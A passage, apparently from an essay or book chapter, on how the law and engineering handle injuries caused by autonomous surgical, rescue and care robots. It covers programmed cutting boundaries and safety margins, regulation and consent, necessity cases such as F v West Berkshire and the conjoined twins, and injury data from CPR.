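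In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went on to test a robot on living animals. A surgeon first operated on four rabbits using ordinary keyhole instruments fitted with motion sensors, which gave the team 849 usable demonstrations of removing an appendix. The team trained the robot on these, then used it on four other rabbits with an electrosurgical tool, which cuts by heating tissue. In three, the robot went from approaching the appendix to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the learned program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

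The surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached. Software was supposed to recognise the stage from the video, but its result matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The robot therefore carried out each stage at the surgeon's direction and could not have run the operation alone.

The humanoid robots that operated on pigs in 2026 had less autonomy than either of these systems, because surgeons controlled them remotely. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reports two gallbladder removals on live pigs, the first using one humanoid with a human assistant and the second using two humanoids side by side. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* adds that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, so the operations took much longer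 than with specialised systems.

The laboratory results only partly support the claim, made to the university by one of the surgeons, that the humanoid was as precise as a specialised surgical robot. When 18 participants moved rubber rings between pegs, they made about as many errors with the humanoid as with a research version of the da Vinci. When the humanoid traced straight lines, its instrument strayed by about 1.3 mm, close to the 1 mm typical of clinical systems. On circles 80 mm across, it strayed by about 10 mm, which would be dangerous near a bile duct. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports that the researchers expect clinical use to remain years away.

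### Turning an agreed injury into a limit

A patient agrees to an operation in words, which must be translated into numbers for the robot's controller. For a knee replacement, the planner uses a scan to mark the volume of bone to remove. The surgeon then registers the scan, which means matching it to the position of the patient's leg. Everything outside the planned volume becomes a no-go region.

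The controller can enforce that boundary by stopping the tool or by resisting it. With some robots, the surgeon holds the tool and motors push back when it crosses the boundary. In the simplest design, the resisting force is F = k × d, where d is the distance past the boundary and k is the stiffness the engineers chose. If k is 10 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes with 20 newtons will still get 2 mm past the boundary. Stopping the tool prevents this, but it can leave a blade at rest inside the patient.

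Either way, engineers have to draw the boundary inside the agreed region and leave a margin for error:

margin ≥ registration error + tracking error + tissue movement + (speed × delay)

The last term alone can be large. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before their arm began to respond to a command, and they capped its speed at 50 mm per second. At that speed, the arm would travel more than 4 mm before it began to respond to a stop command.

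Force limits guard against a different error. The controller can halt a cutter that meets unexpected resistance, which may mean it has struck the wrong tissue. But soft organs tear under small forces, and an electrosurgical tool needs hardly any force to burn through them. Yee and colleagues therefore put conditions on the current as well. Their tool fired only if the learned program's signal passed a threshold, the program had issued the firing command twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, someone had armed the system, and the operator's interlock allowed it. None of these conditions tests whether the tissue between the jaws is the appendix, so the surgeon watching the screen had to check that.

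The team also protected the abdominal wall, which an instrument can strain by pulling sideways where it enters. Specialised surgical robots usually fix this pivot point mechanically, but general-purpose arms and humanoids must do this in software. The rabbit robot would abort if its instrument moved more than 5 mm off the pivot. Under the learned program, the instrument never moved more than 0.84 mm off it, and every breach of the limit that day happened while a human was controlling the arms.

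Limits of this kind are not enough to make a robot a good surgeon, because it could obey them all by doing nothing. In the researchers' simulations, the design that broke the entry-point limit least often (in 6% of runs) completed its approach to the appendix in only 44%. They chose a design that broke the limit in 19% of runs but completed the approach in 81%. Closer imitation of the surgeon did not guarantee safety either. As the researchers let more of the robot's vision network adapt to the demonstrations, its errors in predicting the surgeon's movements fell slightly, but violations rose from 6% to 69%.

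When a limit stops the robot, somebody has to take over. The surgeon in the rabbit experiment could do so immediately, having supervised from the console with the instruments already in place. Nordqvist points out that surgeons learn by performing routine steps, which are also the most likely to be automated first, so training programmes will have to preserve the skills needed for a sudden hand-over.

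### A lump outside the agreed region

Suppose a patient agrees to let a robot remove her gallbladder, cutting by itself within a region the surgeon has marked. During the operation, the camera shows an unexpected lump on her liver, 3 cm outside that region. The legal limits on what the robot or surgeon may do depend on the circumstances and can differ from the programmed boundary.

| Situation | Consent | Necessity | Programmed boundary |
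|---|---|---|---|
| The lump looks suspicious but can wait | Does not cover cutting it | Does not apply, since the surgeon can ask her when she wakes | Blocks the cut |
| The lump is bleeding dangerously | Does not cover cutting it | Allows what is needed to stop the bleeding, unless she validly refused this beforehand | Blocks the cut |
| She agreed beforehand to a biopsy of anything suspicious | Covers a biopsy, but not removing part of the liver | Not needed for the biopsy | Blocks the cut until the surgeon changes it |
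| The lump is on the bile duct, inside the marked region | Does not cover cutting it | Depends on the urgency | Allows the cut |

The robot's boundary matches the law when the lump can wait, but it is stricter than the law when the lump is bleeding, because it still blocks a cut that the law would allow. Letting the robot enlarge its own region in an emergency could remedy this, but a robot that mistook a shadow for blood would then lift its own restraint when there was no emergency. It is safer for the robot to stop and for the surgeon to authorise the extra cut or make it herself.

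That solution depends on having a surgeon within reach. The San Diego team hopes to send humanoids to remote communities and battlefields, where a connection may fail during an operation. A designer could authorise a few emergency measures in advance for such cases, beginning with pressure on the wound, which does far less damage than cutting if the robot has misjudged the situation.

The lump on the bile duct is the most troubling case, because the boundary would permit a serious injury to which the patient never agreed. The boundary defines only a region, while consent covers particular acts for particular purposes. The robot therefore needs a list of authorised acts as well as a map, so that permission to divide one duct does not allow it to cut whatever lies nearby.

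### Counting the injuries nobody planned

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Reported deaths and injuries came to an estimated 83 per 100,000 procedures, and the rate changed little from year to year. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in nearly 15% of the reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in almost 9%.

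The true rate could be much higher, because hospitals and doctors do not report every injury. Some reports duplicate others, and a report does not establish that the robot caused the injury. Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had about twice as many injuries, deaths and switches to another technique per procedure as gynaecology and urology, but its operations are also more complex, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

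Applying an American injury rate from before 2014 to the 3.15 million procedures performed in 2025 would not give a reliable estimate of current injuries. The older data also come overwhelmingly from robots that surgeons controlled directly, so they are of little use for estimating how often an autonomous robot would cut the wrong tissue.

### How regulators accept injury

Surgical robots are made to cut people, so no regulator could require that they never injure anyone. American law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its "probable risk of injury or illness". The agency considers how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, and how severe, frequent and lasting the harms are. It also considers the alternatives, how uncertain the evidence is, and whether training or a design change could reduce the risk. European law similarly requires a device's risks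 to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients.

Imagine a robotic saw that reduces repeat knee operations from 40 to 25 per 1,000 patients but damages a ligament in 5 more patients per 1,000. A regulator might accept the saw if the ligaments usually heal, but reject it if the damage is disabling. The calculation resembles Lin's net-harm test, except that it covers a whole population of patients. It can show that hospitals may reasonably offer the robot, but each patient still has to decide whether to accept it.

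Most surgical robots reach the American market without a fresh assessment of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 went through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five went through the De Novo route, for devices with no such predecessor. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying clinical test data, though these included all three Level 3 robots.

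Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each version of a device is equivalent to the last, but the small changes add up to a machine very different from the one regulators first examined. A robot could gain considerable autonomy this way. The FDA might instead treat Level 4 and Level 5 robots as high-risk devices, which need premarket approval, its most demanding route. That would provide better evidence but also raise costs, and could shut out small companies and specialties with small markets. A further difficulty is that a robot that makes its own clinical decisions may be practising medicine, which the FDA does not generally regulate.

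### Telling patients, and answering for a wrong cut

Surgeons do not normally tell patients about every instrument they plan to use, and some might argue that a robot's autonomy is another technical detail that surgeons can leave out. They could add that the patient faces no additional risk if the robot has the same complication rate as a surgeon. The standard NHS consent form already states that the hospital cannot guarantee that a particular person will perform the procedure.

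The argument for telling patients is stronger. The same form includes a promise that the *person* will have appropriate experience, which implies a human operator. Under *Montgomery*, the test is what a reasonable patient would think significant, and many would want to know whether a surgeon or a computer controls the blade. Nobody yet knows a new robot's complication rate well, which is a reason to prefer the conventional operation. Patients need to hear which steps the robot performs by itself, who can stop it, and whether a surgeon could do the operation instead, because a level number would mean nothing to most of them.

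A surgeon who failed to mention a robot's autonomy would probably face a claim in negligence rather than battery. In *R v Richardson* (1998), a dentist kept treating patients while suspended from practice. The Court of Appeal held that their consent was still a defence to assault, because they were mistaken about her qualifications but not about her identity or the nature of the treatment. A patient whose surgeon approves and supervises a robot's cuts is in a similar position. If a robot ran the whole operation without a surgeon, the patient could argue more convincingly that she was mistaken about who was operating on her.

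Liability for an unauthorised cut depends on where the error arose. A surgeon who knowingly approves a plan that goes beyond the patient's consent commits a trespass, even if the robot follows it accurately. If a software defect sends the blade outside an approved region, the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. A hospital that let untrained staff use the robot could be liable in negligence. Manufacturers may also have to warn more than one party. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the company had a duty to warn the hospital that bought its robot, and that warning the surgeon was not enough.

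These rules are harder to apply when a learned system makes a bad cut and nobody can find a specific defect. In a 2026 white paper cited by Nordqvist, SAGES, an American society of surgeons, says that clinicians, healthcare systems and AI developers may share responsibility, and calls for clearer standards on validation, monitoring and informed consent. Holding the supervising surgeon solely responsible would be simpler, but fair only if she had a real chance to intervene. In the rabbit experiment, the robot fired its electrosurgical tool for a total of three to five seconds per animal, so a surgeon who noticed a mistake after the current came on might be too late to prevent the injury.

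## Necessity: injuring someone who cannot consent

A surgical robot is allowed to cut a patient because the patient agreed to the operation. Necessity can make it lawful to injure someone who has not agreed, such as a pedestrian in the path of a vehicle, who has no time to, or a man with advanced dementia, who may not be able to.

The word "necessity" covers both injuring someone for his own good and injuring him for somebody else's. Suppose a surgeon reaches an unconscious passenger trapped in a wrecked train. She might amputate his leg to free him, or remove his kidney to save another passenger. English judges accept the amputation without difficulty. They once allowed doctors to sacrifice one patient to save another, but insisted that the case was unique.

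### The elements of necessity

Most versions of the necessity defence have four elements. Someone must be threatened with harm. The act must be needed to avert that harm, so a shove is not justified if a shout would be enough. The harm done must be proportionate to the harm averted. The law also limits whose interests the person acting may sacrifice.

| Element | English common law | Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | German Criminal Code, section 34 |
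|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened harm | An "inevitable and irreparable evil", though not always an emergency | Any harm or evil to the actor or someone else | A present danger to life, limb, liberty, property or another legal interest |
| Means | No more than is reasonably necessary | The actor must believe the act to be necessary | Nothing else can avert the danger, and the act is an adequate means of doing so |
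| Proportion | The harm done is not disproportionate to the harm averted | The harm averted is greater | The interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed |
| Limit on sacrifice | No defence to murder, apart from one case about conjoined twins | No ban on killing one person to save several | Courts do not weigh lives against each other |

The English wording on harm, means and proportion comes from Sir James Stephen, a Victorian judge whom courts still quote. Under the Model Penal Code, the actor need only believe that the act was necessary, but a court decides whether the harm avoided was greater than the harm caused. Someone who carelessly created the emergency cannot use the Code's necessity defence, section 3.02, against a charge of any crime that can be committed through carelessness. For example, if a company carelessly sent out a robot with faulty brakes, and the robot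 swerved to avoid a crowd and killed a bystander, the company could not use the defence against a charge of negligent homicide.

The three standards of proportion can lead to different results. If harm is scored from 0 to 100 and a rescuer inflicts 40 to avert 45, the Model Penal Code allows the injury because 45 is greater than 40. An English court would probably not call it disproportionate. A German court would not allow it, because 45 does not substantially outweigh 40. Judges never have to state such numbers, but a programmer who wants a robot to compare harms has to set how far the harm averted must exceed the harm inflicted.

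Section 3.02 has influenced scholars more than American legislatures. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence. The encyclopedia article *Justification* notes that states that did borrow from the Code often altered it. For example, the *Choice of evils* provision in the Hawaii Revised Statutes follows the Code closely but adds that the harm must be imminent.

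### F v West Berkshire

The leading English case on injuring someone for her own good is the House of Lords' decision in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989). F was 36 and had lived in a mental hospital since she was 14. She had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five and could not express her views in words, though she could show what she liked and disliked. She had willingly begun a sexual relationship with another patient and probably enjoyed it. Psychiatrists thought pregnancy would be disastrous for her, because she would not understand it and could not cope with labour or a baby. She could not take the pill reliably, and if a coil caused an infection, she could not describe the symptoms. Her doctors and her mother wanted surgeons to sterilise her by tying her fallopian tubes.

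Everyone in the case accepted that the operation was best for F, but nobody could consent to it. F lacked the capacity, and in 1960 the courts had lost their power to decide for such adults. Counsel for the Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity, argued that no one could therefore lawfully treat or care for such adults. Lord Goff found this startling, since it would also apply to a nurse looking after an unconscious patient.

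The judges held that the operation was lawful. Under Lord Brandon's test, a doctor may operate on an adult who cannot consent if the operation is in the patient's *best interests*, meaning that it must save the patient's life, improve their physical or mental health, or stop their health from getting worse. F was physically healthy, so the argument for sterilising her was that pregnancy would harm her mental health.

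Lord Goff looked for the principle behind this test. The older necessity cases mostly concerned property, such as the houses pulled down to stop the Great Fire of London. He identified another group, in which someone acts to help a person who has not consented. For example, a man who seizes another and drags him out of the path of an oncoming vehicle "commits no wrong". In such cases, Lord Goff required that it be impracticable to communicate with the person being helped, and that the act be what a reasonable person would do in the best interests of the person being helped.

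Lord Goff held that necessity can justify acting without consent even when there is no emergency, though an emergency is the usual reason why nobody can ask. He traced the principle to ships' masters who had to act for owners they could not reach for months. Similarly, a man who cannot speak or move after a stroke cannot give consent, so a nurse may wash and dress him every day. How much others may do also depends on how long the incapacity will last. A surgeon treating a patient knocked unconscious in an accident should do only what cannot reasonably wait until the patient wakes.

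This is a looser idea of necessity than Stephen's. Lord Goff expressly rejected the view that doctors must show the treatment itself to be necessary. The necessity is that someone must decide for a patient who cannot, and that person may choose routine dentistry as well as life-saving surgery. German doctors reach a similar result through *presumed consent*, which lets them give an unconscious patient treatment that cannot wait if the patient would probably have wanted it.

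Lord Goff also said that necessity does not allow a stranger to intervene if someone more appropriate is available and willing, or allow anyone to act against the known wishes of a person who is able to form them rationally. Maddever (2025), in *The Principle of Necessity in Contemporary Australian Health Law*, describes an example from New South Wales. Doctors put an unconscious man on dialysis, and then a document came to light in which he had refused it 11 months earlier. The court held that the doctors had been right to start the treatment and should now withdraw it. A robot that treats or rescues people therefore needs some way to receive a refusal, including after it has begun.

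### Who decides what is best

The judges in F's case disagreed about how strictly to check a doctor's opinion of what is best. The negligence test from *Bolam* (1957), which *Sidaway* had applied to warnings about risk, lets a doctor follow any responsible body of medical opinion. The three judges who heard the first appeal thought this too lenient where the patient cannot refuse. Lord Donaldson would have treated disagreement from a significant minority of doctors as a serious reason not to operate. Lord Justice Neill would have allowed the operation only if most experts in the field thought it unreasonable to withhold it.

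The House of Lords returned to the *Bolam* test. Lord Brandon feared that a stricter test would deny people like F treatment that other adults could have. Lord Bridge did not want doctors to risk a trespass claim if they treated a patient and a negligence claim if they did not.

The *Bolam* test protected doctors better than it protected patients. Responsible bodies of doctors can disagree about whether to sterilise a woman, and under *Bolam* her surgeon may follow either view, although the two courses cannot both be best for her. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2000 in *Re S*, another sterilisation case, holding that *Bolam* only identifies the acceptable options and that the judge must then choose the best one. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now governs most of these decisions in England and Wales. Whoever decides must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs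 and values, consult carers and relatives where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive course would work.

A power to injure people for their own good can be abused for the carer's benefit. Lord Griffiths worried that institutions would sterilise women for the convenience of staff. He wanted to make it unlawful to sterilise a woman like F without a court's approval, but his colleagues said only that applying to the court was highly desirable. Lord Brandon pointed out that medical care would "grind to a halt" if every treatment needed a judge.

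Later events bore out Lord Griffiths's concern. In the *Bournewood* case in 1998, the Law Lords relied on necessity to uphold a hospital's decision to keep an autistic man who could not consent but had not tried to leave. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2004 that the hospital had violated his right to liberty, because its staff had taken complete control of him on their own clinical judgement and without procedural safeguards. Maddever reports that Western Australia's guardianship board thought necessity an inappropriate basis for restraining people to manage their behaviour without a guardian's consent.

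Care homes face the same temptation when they set up a robot. A manager who wants every resident washed by nine o'clock can build that aim into the robot's schedule and claim that this serves the residents' best interests. It would be safer for a named person to make the decision and record the reasons and the kinds of contact the robot may use, and for relatives to be able to challenge it.

### Injuring one person to save another

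F's operation was for F's benefit, but in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2000), the Court of Appeal considered an operation that would kill one of the patients. Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were baby girls joined at the lower abdomen. Mary's heart and lungs could not support her, so she lived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood through an artery they shared. The strain would probably kill both within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer. Surgeons could separate them and give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes of losing the shared artery. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, would not agree to kill one daughter to save the other.

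The trial judge had allowed the operation, reasoning that it only withdrew Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may withdraw artificial feeding. All three appeal judges rejected that reasoning because surgeons would be cutting into Mary's body. They still allowed the operation, each for different reasons.

Lord Justice Ward reasoned that the doctors had conflicting duties, to Mary not to operate and to Jodie to operate, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence on Jodie's behalf, since Mary was draining her sister's blood, though innocently. Ward limited his ruling to cases in which it is impossible to save X without killing Y, Y's continued existence will inevitably kill X within a short time, and Y can never live independently, whatever doctors do.

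Lord Justice Brooke found that the operation met all three of Stephen's requirements. He had to distinguish *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate an ailing cabin boy were convicted of murder. The judges in that case had asked who could decide such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. Brooke answered that nobody had to select Mary, because she was already "self-designated for a very early death", and that doctors could almost always bring such a case to court before operating.

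Lord Justice Robert Walker argued that separation was in Mary's interests too, because it would give her a whole body of her own, even in death. He added that her death would be a foreseen result of the surgery but not its purpose. If he was right about Mary's interests, the case hardly differs from F's. But Ward and Brooke disagreed, and it is hard to see how an operation that kills a child within minutes could benefit her.

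The Archbishop of Westminster objected in written submissions that saving one person by a lethal assault on another is a grave injustice, and that nobody should invade a person's body unless it benefits that person. The Pro-Life Alliance argued that under the European Convention on Human Rights the duty not to kill intentionally outweighs the duty to protect life. Brooke and Walker replied that "intentionally" in the Convention covers only acts whose purpose is to kill. Surgeons performed the operation. Mary died and Jodie survived.

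Of the judges' reasons, Ward's comparison with self-defence does the most to keep the exception narrow. Mary's short life expectancy cannot be enough, because the cabin boy was also likely to die soon, and so are many hospital patients whose organs could save others. Unlike them, Mary was the source of the danger. The passenger in the wrecked train does not threaten the one who needs a kidney, so nothing in the Court of Appeal's decision would allow a surgeon or a robot to take his kidney.

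### Justification or excuse

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity makes an act right or only makes it forgivable. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), bad weather and mechanical trouble had forced a drug-smuggling ship to shelter on the Canadian coast. Most of the judges in Canada's Supreme Court treated necessity as an excuse for someone under pressure that no ordinary person could withstand. Justice Wilson thought it could also justify an act if the person was fulfilling a conflicting legal duty, such as a duty to rescue, but that it could never justify killing.

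English courts have developed a defence called *duress of circumstances*, which resembles the Canadian majority's excuse. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver drove his stepson to work because his wife had threatened to kill herself otherwise. The appeal judges held that a jury should have considered whether fear of death or serious injury had compelled him to drive, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. In *Re A*, Brooke contrasted this defence with pure necessity, in which nothing overwhelms the person's mind and they claim only that avoiding the greater harm was right. But he accepted that English law draws no clear line between justification and excuse, and Walker thought it did not matter which label was used.

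Whether necessity is a justification or an excuse makes no difference to a defendant, who goes free either way, but it matters to everyone else involved. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, a man froze on a rope ladder and blocked the escape of the people below, who eventually pushed him off. If pushing him was justified, other passengers could lawfully have helped and he arguably had no right to fight back, whereas if it was only excused, he was entitled to hold on.

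German law separates necessity as a justification from necessity as an excuse. Under section 34, a person does not act unlawfully if the interest he protects substantially outweighs the one he harms. Under section 35, a person acts unlawfully but "without guilt" if he acts to save himself, a relative or another person close to him from danger to life, limb or liberty. Elsewhere, it remains an open question whether necessity justifies or excuses. In 2026 the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission made submissions on the question to Ireland's Supreme Court, in an appeal that concerned protest.

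Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology, argued in a 2017 discussion of driverless cars that an excuse based on fear would not cover a robot or its designer. If necessity only excused people whose will had given way in a crisis, nobody could rely on it to program a machine in advance to injure someone. But he argued that the law sometimes permits deliberate injuries after calm judgement, and gave *Re A* as an example. F's case supports him, since the doctors, her mother and several courts considered her operation for months.

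### Compensation for a justified injury

A person can be right to cause damage and still have to pay for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through or broke. Waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted prudently, but ordered the shipowner to pay because they had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The court compared the case to that of a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

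A dissenting judge thought that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that anyone who lets ships use a dock accepts the risk of storms. The majority's answer is better because the crew made a choice. The majority also accepted that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a drifting ship against the dock. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Vermont's highest court had held a dock owner liable after his employee untied a family's boat in a storm. Together, the cases mean that the dock owner must let the ship stay and the shipowner must pay for the damage. The German Civil Code has a similar rule for property.

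*Vincent* concerned damage to a dock, and whether the same duty to compensate extends to injured people is open to argument. The argument for extending it is strongest for people who gain nothing from their injury. If a robot dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her away from a vehicle, she benefits from the rescue, but a bystander who breaks his wrist when the robot knocks him over on its way to her does not. A duty to compensate might discourage human rescuers, but a company that operates thousands of robots can insure against such injuries and include the cost in its prices. The duty would also give the company a financial reason to make its robots gentler.

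### Fixing the trade-off in advance

A court hearing a plea of necessity usually looks back at one person's choice, made with the information available at the time. A robot's designer instead chooses a rule that thousands of machines will apply to people the designer will never meet, and can estimate beforehand how often the rule will go wrong.

Suppose a street robot grabs anyone it believes is about to be hit by a vehicle. Of every 100,000 people it passes, 100 are in danger. It recognises 99% of them and mistakenly grabs 1% of the others, so it grabs 99 people who need rescuing and 999 who do not. A passer-by who made one such mistake on reasonable grounds could expect sympathy from a court. The robot's designer, however, knew before releasing it that it would grab about ten people by mistake for every person it rescued, so each mistake is harder to defend as an unforeseen error. The rule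 might still be acceptable if the grab rarely hurts anyone, but that judgement has to count injuries to the people grabbed by mistake.

English law already allows some decisions in advance. Maddever observes that F's case turned necessity from a defence for past conduct into an authority for future treatment. But the House of Lords authorised only one operation on one woman, whose circumstances the courts had examined in detail. Its order applied only "in the existing circumstances" and allowed anyone involved to return to court if those circumstances changed. A robot's software has no comparable safeguard unless somebody designs one, for instance by programming the robot to request a new decision when the facts differ from those the decision-maker considered.

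Santoni de Sio asked how the law of necessity would permit driverless cars to be programmed for unavoidable collisions. He rejected the rule of always killing the smaller number, partly because there may be no common measure for the value of different lives, and partly because people have rights and duties that a count of deaths leaves out. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a crew had thrown 14 passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and the judge told the jury that sailors owe passengers a special duty of protection. Santoni de Sio argued that carmakers similarly owe pedestrians and cyclists a duty of care because their product is dangerous.

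He concluded that a car may damage property to avoid hurting people, but that nobody should program it to hit people who would otherwise not be involved. He also thought it should not aim for the sturdier of two vehicles because its passengers are more likely to survive, since that would penalise people for buying safe cars. He could imagine a case like *Re A*, in which one car is about to push several others off a bridge and the only way to save them is to push that car off first, but he thought present-day sensors could not identify such a case reliably. He wanted a public authority, preferably an elected one, to set the rules.

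A strong reply in defence of saving the greater number is that nobody knows who the victims will be when an engineer writes the program, so a rule that reduces total deaths could reduce everyone's risk. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have argued along these lines. But a lower total does not guarantee a lower risk for each person, and the argument works only if the rule benefits everyone, or if those it does not benefit have some other reason to accept it. Suppose that in one town, cars that stay on course would kill ten passengers a year, while cars that swerve would kill two passengers and four pedestrians. Swerving would save four lives overall, and a resident who drives and walks about as much as everyone else would be safer. A resident who only walks would be at greater risk, because cars that stay on course would not endanger her in these crashes.

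Another reply is that necessity is the wrong body of law for most of what cars do. An engineer usually decides things like how much room a car should leave a cyclist when a lorry is approaching on the other side, which shifts small risks between them. Engineers rarely decide that a car will kill a particular person. The law of negligence already deals with reasonable risks, and Santoni de Sio's limits on deliberate killing give little guidance on how to divide them.

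Germany has taken up his suggestion that legislators should decide. A 2021 law requires the accident-avoidance system of an autonomous vehicle to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. The law does not specify whether the number of lives at stake should matter. An official ethics commission had said in 2017 that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved in creating them.

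German constitutional law also suggests that the state may have to refuse advance permission for an act that it might not punish afterwards. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that this would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they had only minutes to live. The court did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime. A pilot might claim an excuse, but software that follows a standing instruction to fire depends entirely on the advance permission that the court refused.

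When a robot in rescue or care injures someone, that person is usually the one it is trying to help, so its designer seldom has to decide whom to sacrifice. The designer still has to decide how certain the robot must be before it uses force, and the answer should depend on whether the robot has time to ask. A robot that sees a car one second away from a pedestrian has to act on its best estimate, while one washing a man with dementia can stop and call someone who knows him.

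## Rescue by force: resuscitation, dragging and the duty to act

Doctors have already decided how certain a rescuer must be before using force on someone whose heart may have stopped, and they have measured the resulting injuries. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the rescuer presses on the breastbone 100 to 120 times a minute to keep blood moving until the heart restarts. The patient is unconscious and cannot consent, so the force is justified by necessity.

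### Broken ribs and survival

*Rib fractures and other injuries after cardiopulmonary resuscitation for non-traumatic cardiac arrest* (Van Wijck, Prins and colleagues, 2024) pooled 74 studies of 16,629 adults who had received chest compressions.

| Injury from CPR | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 60% |
| One or more broken ribs | 55% |
| Broken breastbone | 24% |
| Bruised lung | 20% |
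| Bleeding into the space around a lung | 10% |
| Liver injury | 3% |

These studies covered patients who had a scan or an autopsy, and patients who had neither may have fared differently. According to the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), a chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, only 10.5% of American adults treated for a cardiac arrest outside hospital in 2024 lived to leave hospital, and about 8.2% did so with good brain function.

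Most people whose ribs break during CPR die anyway. The injury is still justified, because almost everyone in cardiac arrest would die without CPR and broken ribs usually heal. Survivors feel most of the pain. *Regional analgesia for chest wall injuries related to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes a hospital where doctors referred 81 resuscitated patients to pain specialists, about a quarter of those whose hearts had restarted. Of the 58 who had a chest scan, 49 had broken ribs. A few patients become conscious during compressions, and *2025 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations* (Drennan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rescuers consider giving them very small doses of sedatives or painkillers.

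### Why gentler compressions fail

A rescuer could avoid many of these fractures by pressing less deeply, but the patient would be less likely to live. The American Heart Association tells rescuers to push an average adult's chest down at least 5 cm but no more than 6 cm. Several studies found that survival was better when compressions reached at least 5 cm than when they stayed under 4 cm, and observational research suggests that survival falls again beyond 6 cm. The exact target is open to dispute. *Differences in the performance of resuscitation according to the resuscitation guideline terminology* cites research that put the best depth at about 4.6 cm and led some guideline writers to change "at least 5 cm" to "approximately 5 cm". In a later simulation, rescuers who heard "approximately" pressed less deeply.

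People without training tend to make chest compressions too shallow. In *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality*, staff at German medical practices reached a median depth of 3.1 cm before a course and 4.8 cm after it. Machines can also make compressions too shallow. In *Continuous ventilation versus 30:2 strategy in mechanical cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, one of two compression devices tested on a manikin reached about 5.5 cm and the other only about 3.2 cm.

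A robot whose only instruction was to minimise force would press too gently, or not at all. Its designer has to fix the depth first and minimise force second:

use the smallest force F for which 5 cm ≤ depth ≤ 6 cm

A fixed limit on force would not work either, because some chests are stiffer than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that the force needed rises in proportion to the depth of compression. If one patient's chest needs 80 newtons per centimetre and another's needs 120, a force of 400 newtons will compress the first by 5 cm but the second by only 3.3 cm. A 400-newton limit would spare the second patient some broken ribs but greatly reduce the chance of saving him.

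### Machines that compress the chest

Ambulance crews and hospitals already use CPR machines that can break people's ribs. One type drives a piston against the breastbone, and another tightens a band around the chest. A crew member decides the patient needs CPR, straps the device on and starts it.

Van Wijck and colleagues found that patients were 1.36 times as likely to suffer an injury when crews used a compression device as when they compressed the chest by hand alone. Ribs broke in 73% of patients in the device groups and 56% in the manual groups, and bruising of the heart was much more common with a device (6.9% against 0.8%). However, crews often turn to a device during long resuscitations, which cause more injuries, and Van Wijck and colleagues could not fully adjust for this difference. *Abdominal organ injury in cardiac arrest* describes one study in which 29% of patients in the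 device group had liver injuries, but their resuscitations had lasted nearly twice as long as those in the manual group.

Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning the method at random. Drennan and colleagues reviewed 11 of them. Most found no difference in survival, and the two that counted injuries found no difference in those either. However, *Comparison of manual chest compression versus mechanical chest compression* pooled 13 studies and found better odds of a good neurological outcome after manual compressions than after mechanical ones, though results varied widely between studies.

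A mechanical device can keep chest compressions at a steady depth for as long as its battery lasts, but this has not increased survival. One possible reason is that crews may have to interrupt compressions or delay an electric shock while they fit the device. Drennan and colleagues advise against using devices routinely, but consider them reasonable where manual compressions are impractical or endanger the crew, such as in a moving ambulance.

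### When to pull someone out of danger

A robot that sees a van heading for a pedestrian has to compare the injury it might prevent with the injury it might cause. The comparison needs four estimates:

- p, the chance that the van will hit her if the robot does nothing
- H, the severity of that injury, on a scale from 0 to 100
- s, the chance that pulling her away will prevent it
- h, the average severity of the injury from the pull

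The pull does more good than harm on average if p × s × H is greater than h.

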